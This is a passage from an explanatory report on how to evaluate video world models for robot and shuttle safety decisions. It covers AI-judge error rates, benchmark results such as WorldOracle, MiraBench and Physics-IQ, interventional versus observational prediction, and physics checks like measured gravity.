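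Automated judges add errors of their own. WorldArena relies on vision-language models, AI systems that answer questions about images, to rate physical interactions and to decide whether a policy has succeeded inside a world model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, warn that such a judge may reward an outcome that looks plausible and miss a subtle error in the action. They argue this without measuring how often it happens, but simple arithmetic shows why the rate matters. Let p be the share of generated videos that show a success, m the share of successes that the judge misses, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The judge then reports a success rate of

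p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the judge marks 5% of successes as failures (m) and 20% of failures as successes (f), a policy that succeeds in 90% of the videos scores 87.5%, and one that succeeds in 10% scores 27.5%. The judge nearly triples the worse policy's apparent success rate. An assessor should ask for both error rates, measured on videos whose correct answer is known. Asking people whether a video looks right is not enough, because a convincing grasp of a milk carton can fool them too.

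Averages hide failures that are concentrated in a few situations. Suppose a shuttle completes 985 of 1,000 simulated drives, and all 15 failures are among the 20 drives in rain at dusk. Its average success rate is 98.5%, but it fails three-quarters of the drives in rain at dusk. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, Wan2.2 and ACT both averaged 50%, but one always succeeded with the plug and never with the bottle, while the other did better with the bottle than with the plug. Results for each task and condition would show where the failures occur, provided the testers ran enough attempts in each.

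These benchmarks also do not set a permitted error for any particular use. For example, no EWMScore corresponds to stopping within a metre of the predicted point. The correlation that WorldArena reports for policies has the same limitation, because it shows whether two sets of success rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the judge in the example above has the same error rates for every policy, its reported success rate is a linear function of p. The reported rates then correlate perfectly with the true rates, and a regulator who required a correlation of 0.95 would accept the judge despite its errors.

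Scores are also reported without the operating conditions under which they hold, and small changes in those conditions can greatly affect performance. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that had achieved very high success rates on LIBERO, varying the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Modest changes reduced success from 95% to below 30%, and the policies were especially sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Changes to the instruction had little effect, but this was not evidence of robustness, because further tests showed that the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A policy that ignores the instruction can still score highly if the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

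The study tested policies in a simulator, so it does not show that world models are equally fragile. But it undermines a common argument for world models, that a policy trained inside one must be good because it scores 95% or more on LIBERO. Camera position was among the conditions to which the tested policies were most sensitive, and a shuttle operator changes it by mounting the camera a little higher than the vendor did.

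Tests lose value as developers use them. When most systems score close to 100%, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate them. If two policies each make 500 attempts and succeed in 97% and 98% of them, the difference is about the size of its own standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Leakage is a separate problem, in which test tasks or close copies end up in the training data. Developers can also tune a model to a public test without copying its contents. Jin and colleagues say that evaluation on one simulator with a fixed set of tasks can inflate rankings in this way. Yu and colleagues recommend hidden tasks and kinds of policies the developer has not seen. The Mill Street claim already lets the agency choose the test stops, and the agency should also keep them secret.

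### Ranking the evidence

Yu and colleagues still see a use for visual metrics, which help developers notice flicker, collapsed images and models that ignore their inputs, and filter out bad training videos. If a model cannot predict ordinary recordings at all, it is unlikely to be useful for anything harder. But they consider it a mistake to base claims about decisions on evidence about pictures, so they rank the evidence on eight levels. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the shuttle.

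| Level | Question | Evidence for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look real? | People mistake the generated street for camera footage |
| L1 | Does it match a recorded future? | A generated drive resembles the recorded one |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | The shuttle brakes for the crossing when the instruction requires it |
| L3 | Is it physically plausible? | Pedestrians do not vanish and wheels stay on the road |
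| L4 | Do different actions have the correct effects? | Weaker braking lengthens the stop by the right amount |
| L5 | Does the model predict outcomes accurately? | It correctly predicts whether the shuttle stops before the crossing |
| L6 | Does it rank policies as reality does? | The safer of two braking policies in the model is also the safer one on the track |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Braking points chosen with the model lead to fewer late stops |

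A model can do well at a higher level without passing every lower one. Some models predict an internal state without generating images, so they have no score at L0, yet researchers have used them successfully for planning. L1 can penalise a good model when several futures are possible and the recording shows only one. Evidence at L7 is the most direct but the hardest to interpret, because a policy's success depends on the reward, the training method and the choice of data as well as on the world model.

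The evidence for two systems can differ in quality even when it addresses the same question. Yu and colleagues credit WorldArena with evidence at L4, but its "action following" metric measures only whether the videos differ, while L4 requires them to differ in the correct way. An assessor should therefore check what was measured as well as the level a paper claims.

To prevent good pictures from compensating for bad predictions, Yu and colleagues suggest replacing the plain average with gates:

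S = G₄G₅G₆(w₄S₄ + w₅S₅ + w₆S₆ + w₇S₇)

Each S on the right is a score at one level, and each w is its weight. Each G is 1 if the model passes at that level and 0 if it fails, so a single failure reduces the total to zero. Scores at L0 to L3 are not included. The proposal does not set the pass marks, and without them a gate is no stricter than an average. For Mill Street, the agency's two limits on the stopping point already provide pass marks.

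The same paper proposes that developers declare a "decision contract" specifying the tasks, the kind of policy, the form of the actions, the horizon and the intended use. Such a contract would have made many published scores easier to interpret. But it doesn't specify a permitted error, and it covers limits such as weather and speed only if the developer includes them under "tasks". A buyer would have to add the permitted error and these limits.

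They acknowledge that visual scores may correlate well with usefulness, which would make the expensive tests unnecessary, and they accept visual scores as a substitute wherever somebody has shown the correlation for the use in question. For the shuttle, that would mean testing several world models on measured stops and checking that the ones with better video also predicted the stopping distance better. The agency would still have to run the braking tests to establish the correlation, but the result might spare the next buyer some of the work.

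Suppose the vendor submits a high VBench score, a high EWMScore and a 97% success rate on LIBERO for a policy trained in its world model. The VBench score is mainly evidence at L0 and L2. The EWMScore combines L0 to L3 with a weak test of L4. The LIBERO result is evidence at L7, but for a robot arm in a simulator. Even if all three results are accurate, the agency has no evidence about braking at L4 or L5, the levels on which the Mill Street claim depends.

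Evidence at L4 is hard to collect because the tester has to start from the same state twice and act differently each time. Testers can reset a conventional simulator exactly, but not a wet road. For physical robots, Yu and colleagues suggest approximations such as carefully restored tabletop scenes, matched segments of recorded runs and simulated reconstructions of real scenes.

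## Testing predictions when the actions change

Driving logs are much cheaper to collect than restaged scenes, but a model that predicts them accurately may have learned only when drivers brake, not what braking does. People often choose their actions because of something the camera misses, which makes it hard to separate the effects of an action from the reasons for it in the logs.

### Observational, interventional and counterfactual predictions

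Suppose the agency has logs of 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a hazard that is missing from the model's data, such as a child the driver can see but the camera cannot. Drivers brake in 90 of these 100 scenes and in 10 of the 900 clear ones. A hazard leads to a near miss in 30% of cases if the driver brakes and in 80% if the driver does not. Clear scenes never lead to a near miss.

| | Driver braked | Driver did not brake |
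|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 90 scenes, 27 near misses | 10 scenes, 8 near misses |
| Clear | 10 scenes, none | 890 scenes, none |
| All scenes | 27 in 100, or 27% | 8 in 900, or 0.9% |

The logs make braking look about 30 times as dangerous as not braking. As an observational prediction, 27% is correct, because it answers the question of how likely a near miss is when we see that a driver has braked. The agency needs an interventional prediction, which says how likely a near miss is if the shuttle brakes whatever the scene contains. Statisticians mark the difference by writing do(brake) for an action that somebody sets deliberately:

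P(near miss | brake) = 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 0% = 27%

P(near miss | do(brake)) = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0% = 3%

Only the weights differ, because hazards make up 90% of the scenes in which drivers braked but 10% of all scenes. By the same calculation, never braking gives a near-miss rate of 0.1 × 80% = 8%. A planner that relied on the logs would never brake, and near misses would rise from the drivers' 35 per 1,000 scenes to 80.

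Testing the model on fresh logs from the same drivers would not reveal the problem, because those logs would show 27% and 0.9% again, and adding more of them would only make the wrong answer more precise. The agency could add a sensor that detects the hazard and compare braking with not braking in hazardous scenes alone, although the logs contain only ten such scenes without braking. Alternatively, it could stage the scenes on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the child, and toss a coin to decide whether to brake in each one. It would expect 15 near misses in 500 scenes with braking and 40 in 500 without, which are the correct rates of 3% and 8%.

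A counterfactual prediction concerns one event that has already happened. For example, if a driver braked and still had a near miss, it might estimate the probability that the near miss would have happened without braking. The scene must have contained a hazard, and out of 100 hazards, 30 go wrong with braking and 80 without. If braking never causes a near miss, every scene that goes wrong with braking would also go wrong without it, so the probability is 100%. If braking sometimes does cause one, for example through a skid, the probability could be as low as a third, because at least 10 of the 100 hazards must go wrong either way, and 10 is a third of 30. Accident investigators need counterfactual predictions, but an approval decision depends mainly on interventional ones.

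Robotics papers often call any altered action sequence a counterfactual. The word is accurate if a simulator restores the exact starting state. But if a tester puts a real milk carton back in roughly the same place and tries a weaker grip, that is a new intervention from a similar state, not a counterfactual.

Logs can also fail to show whether a predictor uses the action it is given, even when there is no hidden hazard. Xu and colleagues prove this for data in which the scene x always determines the action, a = π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) and define h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which ignores the action it is given. The two agree on every recorded example, so any score computed from those recordings will be the same for both. A trained network need not behave like h, since it may generalise from related scenes, but the tester has to change the action to find out.

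### The test procedure

A test with paired executions has five steps:

1. Record real runs, including the starting observations, every command with its timing, and the outcome.
2. Include runs that failed, and execute altered versions of successful runs.
3. Give the model each starting observation and command sequence, and let it generate the rest.
4. Compare the outcomes first, then the motion of the machine and of each object it affects.
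5. Repeat some of the real runs with identical commands to learn how much the results vary naturally.

For their altered runs, Xu and colleagues introduced common errors, such as a weak grip, an early release or an overshoot, at several levels of severity. They left all commands before the error unchanged. When they ran these sequences on one set of simulated tasks, 484 failed, but 1,196 still succeeded. A tester who assumed they would all fail would have marked many correct predictions as errors.

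Small changes to a command test whether a model responds by the right amount. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a small and a larger change to the same command and measures how far each moves the video away from the original. It divides the small change's effect by the larger one's and compares this ratio with the ratio in a conventional simulator. If the ratio is 0.5 in the simulator and 0.9 in the model, the model reacts to the small change almost as strongly as to the large one. This test is stricter than WorldArena's "action following" metric, which rewards any difference. A model that responded half as strongly to both changes would still get the ratio right, so *WorldSimProbe* tests the direction and size of the arm's motion separately.

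An action-swap test applies a robot's commands from one task to the scene of another. The robot arm may then close on empty air, and the model should show that. Co and colleagues also moved or duplicated objects so that the arm would miss them. In their preliminary check of six models, the predictions rarely left out a real contact. Far more often, they showed a false one, with an object moving as if the robot had touched it.

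A team with some of the same members measured how much accuracy models lose on unfamiliar actions. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,750 command sequences in a simulator. Some came from expert demonstrations, while others were swapped, slightly changed, chosen by a policy or sampled from everything the arm could do. All six models trained only on expert demonstrations predicted the gripper's path less accurately for the other actions. The error, which combines position and rotation, was larger by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 cm. This measure tracks only the gripper, so it cannot show whether the carton rose.

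The repeated runs in the last step matter most when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a certain grip lifts the carton in seven of ten identical attempts. A perfect model would show success in 70% of its rollouts, and the probability that a rollout matches a single recorded attempt would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. A model that always showed success would match 70% of the time, so it would score higher than the perfect model against single recordings. With repeats, the tester can compare success frequencies instead. Repeated stops also show whether the Mill Street claim is achievable. The claim allows the shuttle to stop anywhere in a 4 m window around the predicted point, so if stops with identical commands scatter over more than 4 m, no single prediction can satisfy it.

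At Mill Street, the agency could record stops on a track, including some that overran the line, then repeat them with the brakes applied half a second later or with half the force. For an action swap, it could take the commands from a drive past an empty crossing and run them again with a dummy in the road.

### WorldOracle: predictions compared with real runs

The two action-swap studies use simulators as the reference environment, and simulators have errors of their own. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compared seven models with real executions. Its test set contains 335 episodes, almost ten hours in total, of picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. People operated an AgiBot G2 robot in 100 episodes and a YAM robot in 75, and used their own hands in another 100. A policy controlled the G2 in the remaining 60.

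Each human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and consists of many attempts, around 40% of which fail. The gripper closes on nothing, for instance, or water spills on the table. The model receives the first image and the complete command sequence and generates the episode in open loop. Duan and colleagues then score it from 0 to 100 on four measures:

- Physical state correctness: an AI judge checks statements about the scene at the end of each attempt, such as "The banana is on the table."
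- Interaction spatial alignment: software measures how close the arms or hands and the objects stay to their recorded positions.
- Key interaction area fidelity: software compares the appearance of the arms, hands and objects with the recording and ignores the background, so an unchanged street could not hide a missing pedestrian.
- Multi-view action coherence: for models that generate three camera views, software checks the arms' position in each.

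These are the scores for the first 30 seconds of the human-operated episodes:

| Test | Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Key area | Multi-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2 | GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| | IRASim | 55.6 | 54.0 | 38.0 | – |
| | DreamDojo | 53.3 | 54.0 | 44.4 | – |
| | Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 67.4 | 41.4 | – |
| | Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 57.1 | 40.5 | 65.6 |
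| YAM | Cosmos 3 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 40.7 | – |
| | GE-Sim 2.0 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 54.6 | 64.1 |
| | IRASim | 65.2 | 51.5 | 39.7 | – |
| | DreamDojo | 59.1 | 56.4 | 45.8 | – |
| | Ctrl-World | 56.4 | 53.4 | 35.9 | 41.9 |
| Human hands | JointControlVideo | 55.5 | 57.2 | 20.5 | – |
| | OSCAR | 53.2 | 47.5 | 27.5 | – |
| | Cosmos 3 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 22.2 | – |

The gap between arm and object scores matters most for a safety decision. When Duan and colleagues split the spatial score for the AgiBot episodes, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arms but 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. They found the same gap for every model, with both robots and human hands. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but what happens to the object depends on contact, friction and weight, which the model has to infer. In one example, the real robot closes every drawer, while the model predicts the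 robot's motion closely but leaves one drawer open. A vendor's demonstration that the generated shuttle follows its steering commands therefore covers only the easier part of the prediction.

GE-Sim 2.0 has a clear lead on the AgiBot G2, but its developers had already trained it on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. Its lead over the next-best model in the average of the first three measures is 19.9 points on the G2 and 6.8 on the YAM. AgiBot and Nvidia staff helped to write the benchmark, and Cosmos 3 is Nvidia's model, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The scores also do not show which robot is harder to predict, because the training data differed. The models trained on recordings made for the benchmark for the G2, on less similar public data for the YAM, and on no extra data for human hands.

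On the 60 policy episodes, IRASim scored highest for physical state at 62.2, ahead of GE-Sim 2.0 at 57.0. Each figure has a margin of about seven points, so the order could be due to chance. Over complete two-minute episodes, the average of the first three measures fell for every model.

The physical-state score gives partial credit within an attempt, so a score of 72.5 does not mean that the model predicted 72.5% of attempts correctly. For fruit, the judge checks a statement about each piece whose position is clear, including pieces the robot never touched. If the robot moves one of four pieces, a model that gets only that piece wrong still scores 75 for the attempt. The averages also combine successful and failed attempts, so they do not show how often a model showed a failed attempt succeeding.

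The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also makes mistakes. It confirmed every statement when shown the real image that the statement described, but that only tests whether it accepts true statements. Duan and colleagues also took 40 moments when the scene had changed and showed the judge the image from before each change. Its score fell by 67.9% on average. If the old images contradicted all of the new statements, a perfect judge's score would have fallen by 100%, so the judge may have accepted about a third of the false statements. People who compared pairs of predictions agreed with the four measures in 88% to 93% of cases. This supports using the measures to rank models more than to certify one.

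WorldOracle compares each prediction with one real execution, so it cannot separate a model's error from natural variation. *GigaWorld-1* describes another benchmark, WMBench, which pairs more than 324,000 simulated policy rollouts with real robot executions.

### MiraBench and optimism bias

*MiraBench* addresses the question that WorldOracle's averages leave open, by testing on three levels. The first checks whether the video is physically coherent, for example whether objects keep their shape and fall plausibly. The second checks whether the model carries out the commanded task with the right object. On the third, testers alter a successful action so that it should fail, and check whether the model shows the failure. This turns optimism bias into a probability that testers can measure:

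optimism bias = P(model shows success | the action fails in reality)

The benchmark reports the complement, failure preservation, which is 100% for a model that shows every failure. It covers 12 model versions, some driven by motor commands and others by text. In the table, 2B means two billion adjustable weights, and GR1 marks models trained further on recordings of a humanoid robot succeeding at tasks. All scores are out of 100.

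| Model | Input | Object consistency (level 1) | Task completion (level 2) | Failure preservation (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 53.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 30.5 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 30.3 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
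| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 10.3 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 65.2 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 77.2 | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Every model driven by commands missed more than half of the failures. DreamDojo-GR1 14B completed 92% of the ordinary tasks but showed success for 87% of the actions meant to fail. Further training on successes raised the smaller DreamDojo's task completion from 14% to 92% but cut the share of failures it showed correctly by more than half. The larger DreamDojo correctly showed far fewer failures than the smaller one. The text-driven models mostly did better, but their test was easier because their instructions described the failure in words, which a shuttle's commands do not do.

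*MiraBench* points out that a model can show high failure preservation, and so seem to resist optimism, because its videos are too poor to show a recognisable success. An assessor should therefore read the third level together with the first two.

A more serious weakness is that *MiraBench* infers from basic physics that the altered actions fail, without executing them. Xu and colleagues executed the same types of alteration on other tasks and found that most of the altered sequences still succeeded, but on a real arm, three of the four types they tried failed every time. Whether an alteration causes failure therefore depends on its severity and on the task, and some predictions of success that *MiraBench* counts as optimism may be correct. Its figures are good evidence that the models respond too little to altered actions, but weaker evidence of the exact rate.

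### Why demonstrations favour success

People record demonstrations to show a robot how to do a task, so they leave out most failures or delete them. *MiraBench* suggests that a model trained on such data combines two influences, which are what usually happens in a scene like this one and what this particular action implies:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

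Suppose that 95% of the recordings of a carton end with a successful lift, so the odds of success are 19 to 1. The model then receives a command for a weak grip, which it has learned is ten times as likely in failed lifts as in successful ones. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, and the model still predicts success with a probability of about 66%. If half of the recordings had ended in failure, that probability would have been about 9%. With few recorded failures, the model may also never learn how strongly a weak grip predicts failure.

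*MiraBench* offers this as a hypothesis, and its results are consistent with it. But demonstration data does not always bias predictions towards success. In the braking logs, the same kind of purposeful choice made a protective action look dangerous.

### What adding failures can mend

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this optimism by further training a released model on 242 altered action sequences that had failed and 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the 484 test failures fell from 80% to 30%, and to between 30% and 43% over four repetitions of the training. The model also got better at telling successes from failures. Given a random one of each, it rated the success higher 74% of the time, up from about half, which is no better than guessing. But it also rejected 38% of the actions that worked, up from 31%.

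In a comparison with 140 failures of each kind, altered demonstrations widened the average gap between the model's ratings of successes and failures to 0.124, on a scale from 0 to 1, while failures recorded from a working policy widened it to only 0.014. An altered demonstration shares its opening commands with a successful run, which may help the model learn which command changed the outcome, though Xu and colleagues note that the two sets also differed in other ways. Labelling every altered sequence as a failure, including those that had worked, reduced optimism again but also lowered the model's rating of successful actions to 0.147. The gap between successes and failures was then 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the model trained on correct labels.

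In tests with a real robot arm moving a cup, the model showed 27 in 30 failed attempts as closer to success than they were. Training on failures reduced this to 10 in 30, but the improvement did not clearly carry over to picking up a cube. In simulation, the gains spread to two other sets of tasks but not to a third. Better predictions also did not guarantee better control. After training on failed grasps, one system that both predicts and acts opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

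Chen and colleagues found that a wider range of actions in training also reduces errors in the gripper's path. But the recordings WorldOracle provides for training on the AgiBot robot already contain about 20% failed or poor attempts, and the models still made many errors on that robot. An assessor should ask which failures the vendor trained on and reserve entire kinds of failure for the test. If the model was trained on late braking, the assessor should also test weak braking and a brake released too soon.

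### What open-loop replay cannot show

A replay fixes the actions in advance, whereas a working policy would react to what it sees. Suppose the real gripper misses a piece of fruit and the policy reaches for it again. If the model wrongly shows a successful grasp, the replayed commands make the simulated arm reach for fruit it already holds. A policy running inside the model would have moved on to the next step, so the comparison is of little use after that first error. Reka's *WorldModelGym* identifies the missing measurement as what happens to an agent whose decisions depend on the model's predictions. Measuring this requires a closed-loop comparison.

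Replay also covers only actions someone took, whereas a planner searches for others and tends to choose those the model overrates. Suppose a model wrongly predicts success for 5% of failing actions. If a planner considers 20 failing actions and the errors are independent, the chance that the model predicts success for at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agency should therefore let the planner choose braking points using the model, have the shuttle brake at those points on the track, and add the results to the test set.

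## Checking physical consistency

A tester can check any rollout for violations of physical laws, even without a recording to compare it with. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish, and a shuttle should not speed up while it brakes on a level road. These checks are useful because a paired execution requires a real run with the same commands, and nobody has recorded most of the actions a planner considers.

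Evaluators can check physical consistency by asking people or AI judges whether the motion in a world model's output looks plausible, or by measuring positions and times in the output and calculating whether they fit a physical law. Benchmarks report both kinds of result as "physics", but a judge may accept a fall that takes twice as long as it should.

### What a tester can check

| Property | Check | Main difficulty |
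|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Follow each object and flag sudden appearances and disappearances | Objects can leave the view or pass behind others |
| Stable geometry | Compare the positions of fixed points from several viewpoints | The tester must know how the camera moved |
| Conservation of mass | Compare the size of solid objects, or the volume of a liquid, over time | A camera shows volume, not mass |
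| Conservation of momentum | Add up mass times velocity before and after a collision | The tester needs the masses and the distances from the camera |
| Contact and support | Check that objects move only when something pushes them, and fall when nothing holds them up | The point of contact is often hidden |
| Friction | Measure how quickly a sliding object speeds up or slows down | Slow playback can look like friction |
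| Fluids | Compare levels in containers of known shape, or compare the flow with repeated recordings | Splashes differ from one pour to the next |

Testers do much of this checking with tracking software. *PVBench* (2026) uses SAM 3, a program that outlines an object in each frame, to detect objects that suddenly appear or disappear. It also tracks each object's centre to calculate speed and acceleration. To check geometry, the tester needs to know how the camera moved between two frames. Each fixed point in the first frame can then appear only along one line in the second. If the corner of a kerb appears off its line, the model has wrongly changed the kerb's position.

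Momentum is harder to check because it depends on mass. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) notes that a viewer cannot work out momentum or kinetic energy from a video without knowing the masses, so its simulated balls all have the same density and a larger ball is always heavier. *PVBench* instead specifies the ratio of the masses in the prompt. Suppose a ball moving at 3 m/s hits a stationary one, and afterwards they move in the same direction at 1 and 4 m/s. If the first ball is twice as heavy, the total is 2 × 3 = 6 before the collision and 2 × 1 + 4 = 6 after it, so momentum is conserved. If the balls are equally heavy, the total rises from 3 to 5, and the same video fails the check.

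*VideoGen-Agent* (2026) passes a collision if momentum changes by no more than 10%. It measures motion across the image, so camera movement, perspective and changes in an object's distance can affect the result, as the paper acknowledges. Some checks of mass are even less direct. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) compares an object's visual features with those in a simulated video and assumes that a consistent appearance implies a consistent mass. Such a check could not distinguish a full milk carton from an empty one.

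### Ratings of plausibility

*VideoPhy* (2024) asked people whether videos generated from text matched the text and whether they obeyed physical common sense. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers also trained a model on them to rate further videos. On unfamiliar prompts, the model outperformed Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.5 by 9 points at judging whether videos matched the text and by 15 at judging physical common sense. *VideoPhy-2* (2025) added labels for the physical laws each video broke.

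PhyGenBench, introduced in *Towards World Simulator* (2024), splits the judgement into three stages because AI judges did poorly when they rated physics directly from the whole video. The judge first looks for the key event, such as an egg breaking on a rock, then checks the order of events, and finally rates how natural the whole video looks. This can catch an egg that breaks before it lands but may miss one that falls too slowly.

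*WorldModelBench* (NeurIPS 2025) uses 350 prompts from seven fields of application to test video models for five common violations of physics. For example, it counts an object that changes size irregularly as a breach of conservation of mass. Li, Fang and colleagues collected 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 models and used them to train an automated judge, whose error in predicting violations was 9.9% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with any automated judge, an assessor would still need to know how often it misses violations and how often it reports ones that aren't there.

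*WorldReasonBench* is more recent and much broader. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, gave 11 video generators an initial image and an instruction in each of 436 cases. One AI model answers questions about the resulting video, and another marks the answers. The main score combines the share of correct answers, A, with the average score on questions about the order of events and their causes, D:

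score = A^0.8 × D^0.2

The best generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 39.8 out of 100. The other four commercial systems scored between 32.4 and 35.3, and the six open-source models between 14.4 and 17.9. These scores reflect more than physics, because the cases also include social situations, logic puzzles and diagrams. Even the "world knowledge" category, in which Google's Veo 3.1-Fast scored 55.0, covers weather and cultural norms as well as physics, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*.

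The formula also penalises poor dynamics only mildly. A model that answers half of all questions correctly but only a fifth of those about order and causes still scores about 42, compared with 50 if it got half of those right too. Wu and colleagues checked their scores against ratings by 15 trained people, but 30% of each human rating was for visual appeal. Their AI judge receives only four frames per second of video. A half-second fall spans about two intervals between frames, too few to measure acceleration.

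### Physics-IQ and its revision

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. It contains 396 eight-second videos of 66 experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single image and generates the next five seconds.

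Three of the four metrics compare the areas of the image where something moves. The simplest divides the area in which both videos show motion by the area in which at least one does. The other two also account for when the motion happens or how much there is. The fourth metric measures pixel error. Even two recordings of the same real experiment differ, scoring 0.678 on average on the simplest metric, so the benchmark scales its results to give such a pair 100.

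In January 2025, the best of eight model versions had a physics score of 29.5. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos, which an AI judge could tell from real ones only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. But Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0, partly because it often cut to another shot, which the metrics penalise heavily. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, although eight data points are too few to rule one out.

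Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts, and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. Some prompts were simply wrong about what happens. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. In June 2026, they published these results for six models, each averaged over four runs:

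| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third without any change to the model. On the original scale, the highest published score had by then reached 62.6, more than double the best score of January 2025. It came from a method that uses a second world model to improve a generator's physics. It is not comparable with the scores in the right-hand column, which were calculated differently.

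Such results can go out of date quickly. Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in a single run in October 2025, but averaged 12.7 when Rädsch and colleagues retested it in April 2026. They confirmed the drop with further runs. Scores should therefore be reported with the model version, as in the Mill Street claim.

Because Physics-IQ uses real recordings, it is more objective than a plausibility rating and can cover splashes and other effects that are hard to reduce to the path of one object. But its metrics don't measure gravity, momentum or friction, and Motamed and colleagues describe them as proxies for physical understanding. Like any comparison with a single recording, it can also penalise a valid outcome, such as a ball that bounces to the left instead of the right.

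### Measuring a fall

Suppose that an object in a generated video falls 1.10 m from rest in 0.5 s. Without air resistance, h = ½gt², which gives an acceleration of

g = 2h / t² = 2 × 1.10 / 0.5² = 8.8 m/s²

This is about 10% less than the real value of 9.81 m/s². But at 30 frames a second the fall lasts only 15 frames, and because the formula squares the time, an error of one frame changes the result by about 2/15, or 13%. A fall of 14 frames would give 10.1 m/s² and one of 16 frames would give 7.7 m/s². The real value lies between these, so we can't conclude from this clip that the model's gravity is wrong.

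A higher frame rate would make the test more precise. At 240 frames a second, a one-frame error changes the result by less than 2%, which is small enough for a 10% fault to show. The model itself has to generate the extra frames, because frames that software inserts afterwards don't show when the object actually landed. A longer fall also reduces the effect of a one-frame error. At the same acceleration, an object takes one second to fall 4.4 m, which halves that effect.

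If neither is possible, the tester can use the object's position in every frame instead of only at the start and end of the fall. If the tracking errors in the 16 positions are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, fitting a parabola gives g with a standard error of about 0.24 m/s². A result of 8.8 m/s² would then be about four standard errors below 9.81 m/s², which is strong evidence of a fault.

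Averaging the results from repeated clips reduces random error. If the typical error in one clip is 13%, the error in the average of n independent clips is about 13% / √n, or 5% for seven clips and less than 3% for 25. Averaging does not remove an error that all the clips share. If the software always detects the landing one frame late, the average will be wrong too. Similarly, a tester who measures the fall by comparing it with the object's size, and assumes that the object is 10% smaller than it is, will calculate a g 10% too low.

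Models tested in 2025 made errors far larger than mistiming the landing by one frame could explain. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six models images of a ball at a known height and calculated g from the time the ball took to land. They ran each of 75 scenes with four random starting values. The models' averages ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², close to gravity on the Moon. Stating the height and the ball's size in the prompt helped little.

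A video could show correct physics in slow motion, so Thozhiyoor and colleagues estimated how much each model slowed time in 30 scenes and corrected for it in the other 45. This brought Veo 3's average gravitational acceleration to 9.39 m/s², close to the real 9.81 m/s². Individual falls still ranged from 1.26 to 29.11 m/s², so an assessor who saw only the average would overestimate the model's accuracy.

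They also devised a test that needs neither a ruler nor a clock. Two identical balls start to fall at the same moment from heights h₁ and h₂, and their landing times should satisfy

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

A ball dropped from 4 m should take twice as long to land as one dropped from 1 m, whatever the frame rate, scale or strength of gravity. Most models failed this test. In Veo 3's videos, the upper ball took an average of 6.7 frames longer than the lower one to fall the same distance. A model that applied the Moon's gravity to both balls would still pass, because the test checks consistency, not accuracy.

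### A consistent world can be wrong

In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately. They recorded real experiments with 16 infrared cameras that locate markers to within a millimetre, then gave six newer video models images of the same set-ups. The last column shows the closest result from any model, and that model may differ from row to row.

| Quantity | Real value | Closest model |
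|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of a wooden cube on a slope | 2.58 m/s² | 2.06 m/s² |
| The same for plastic | 2.57 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² |
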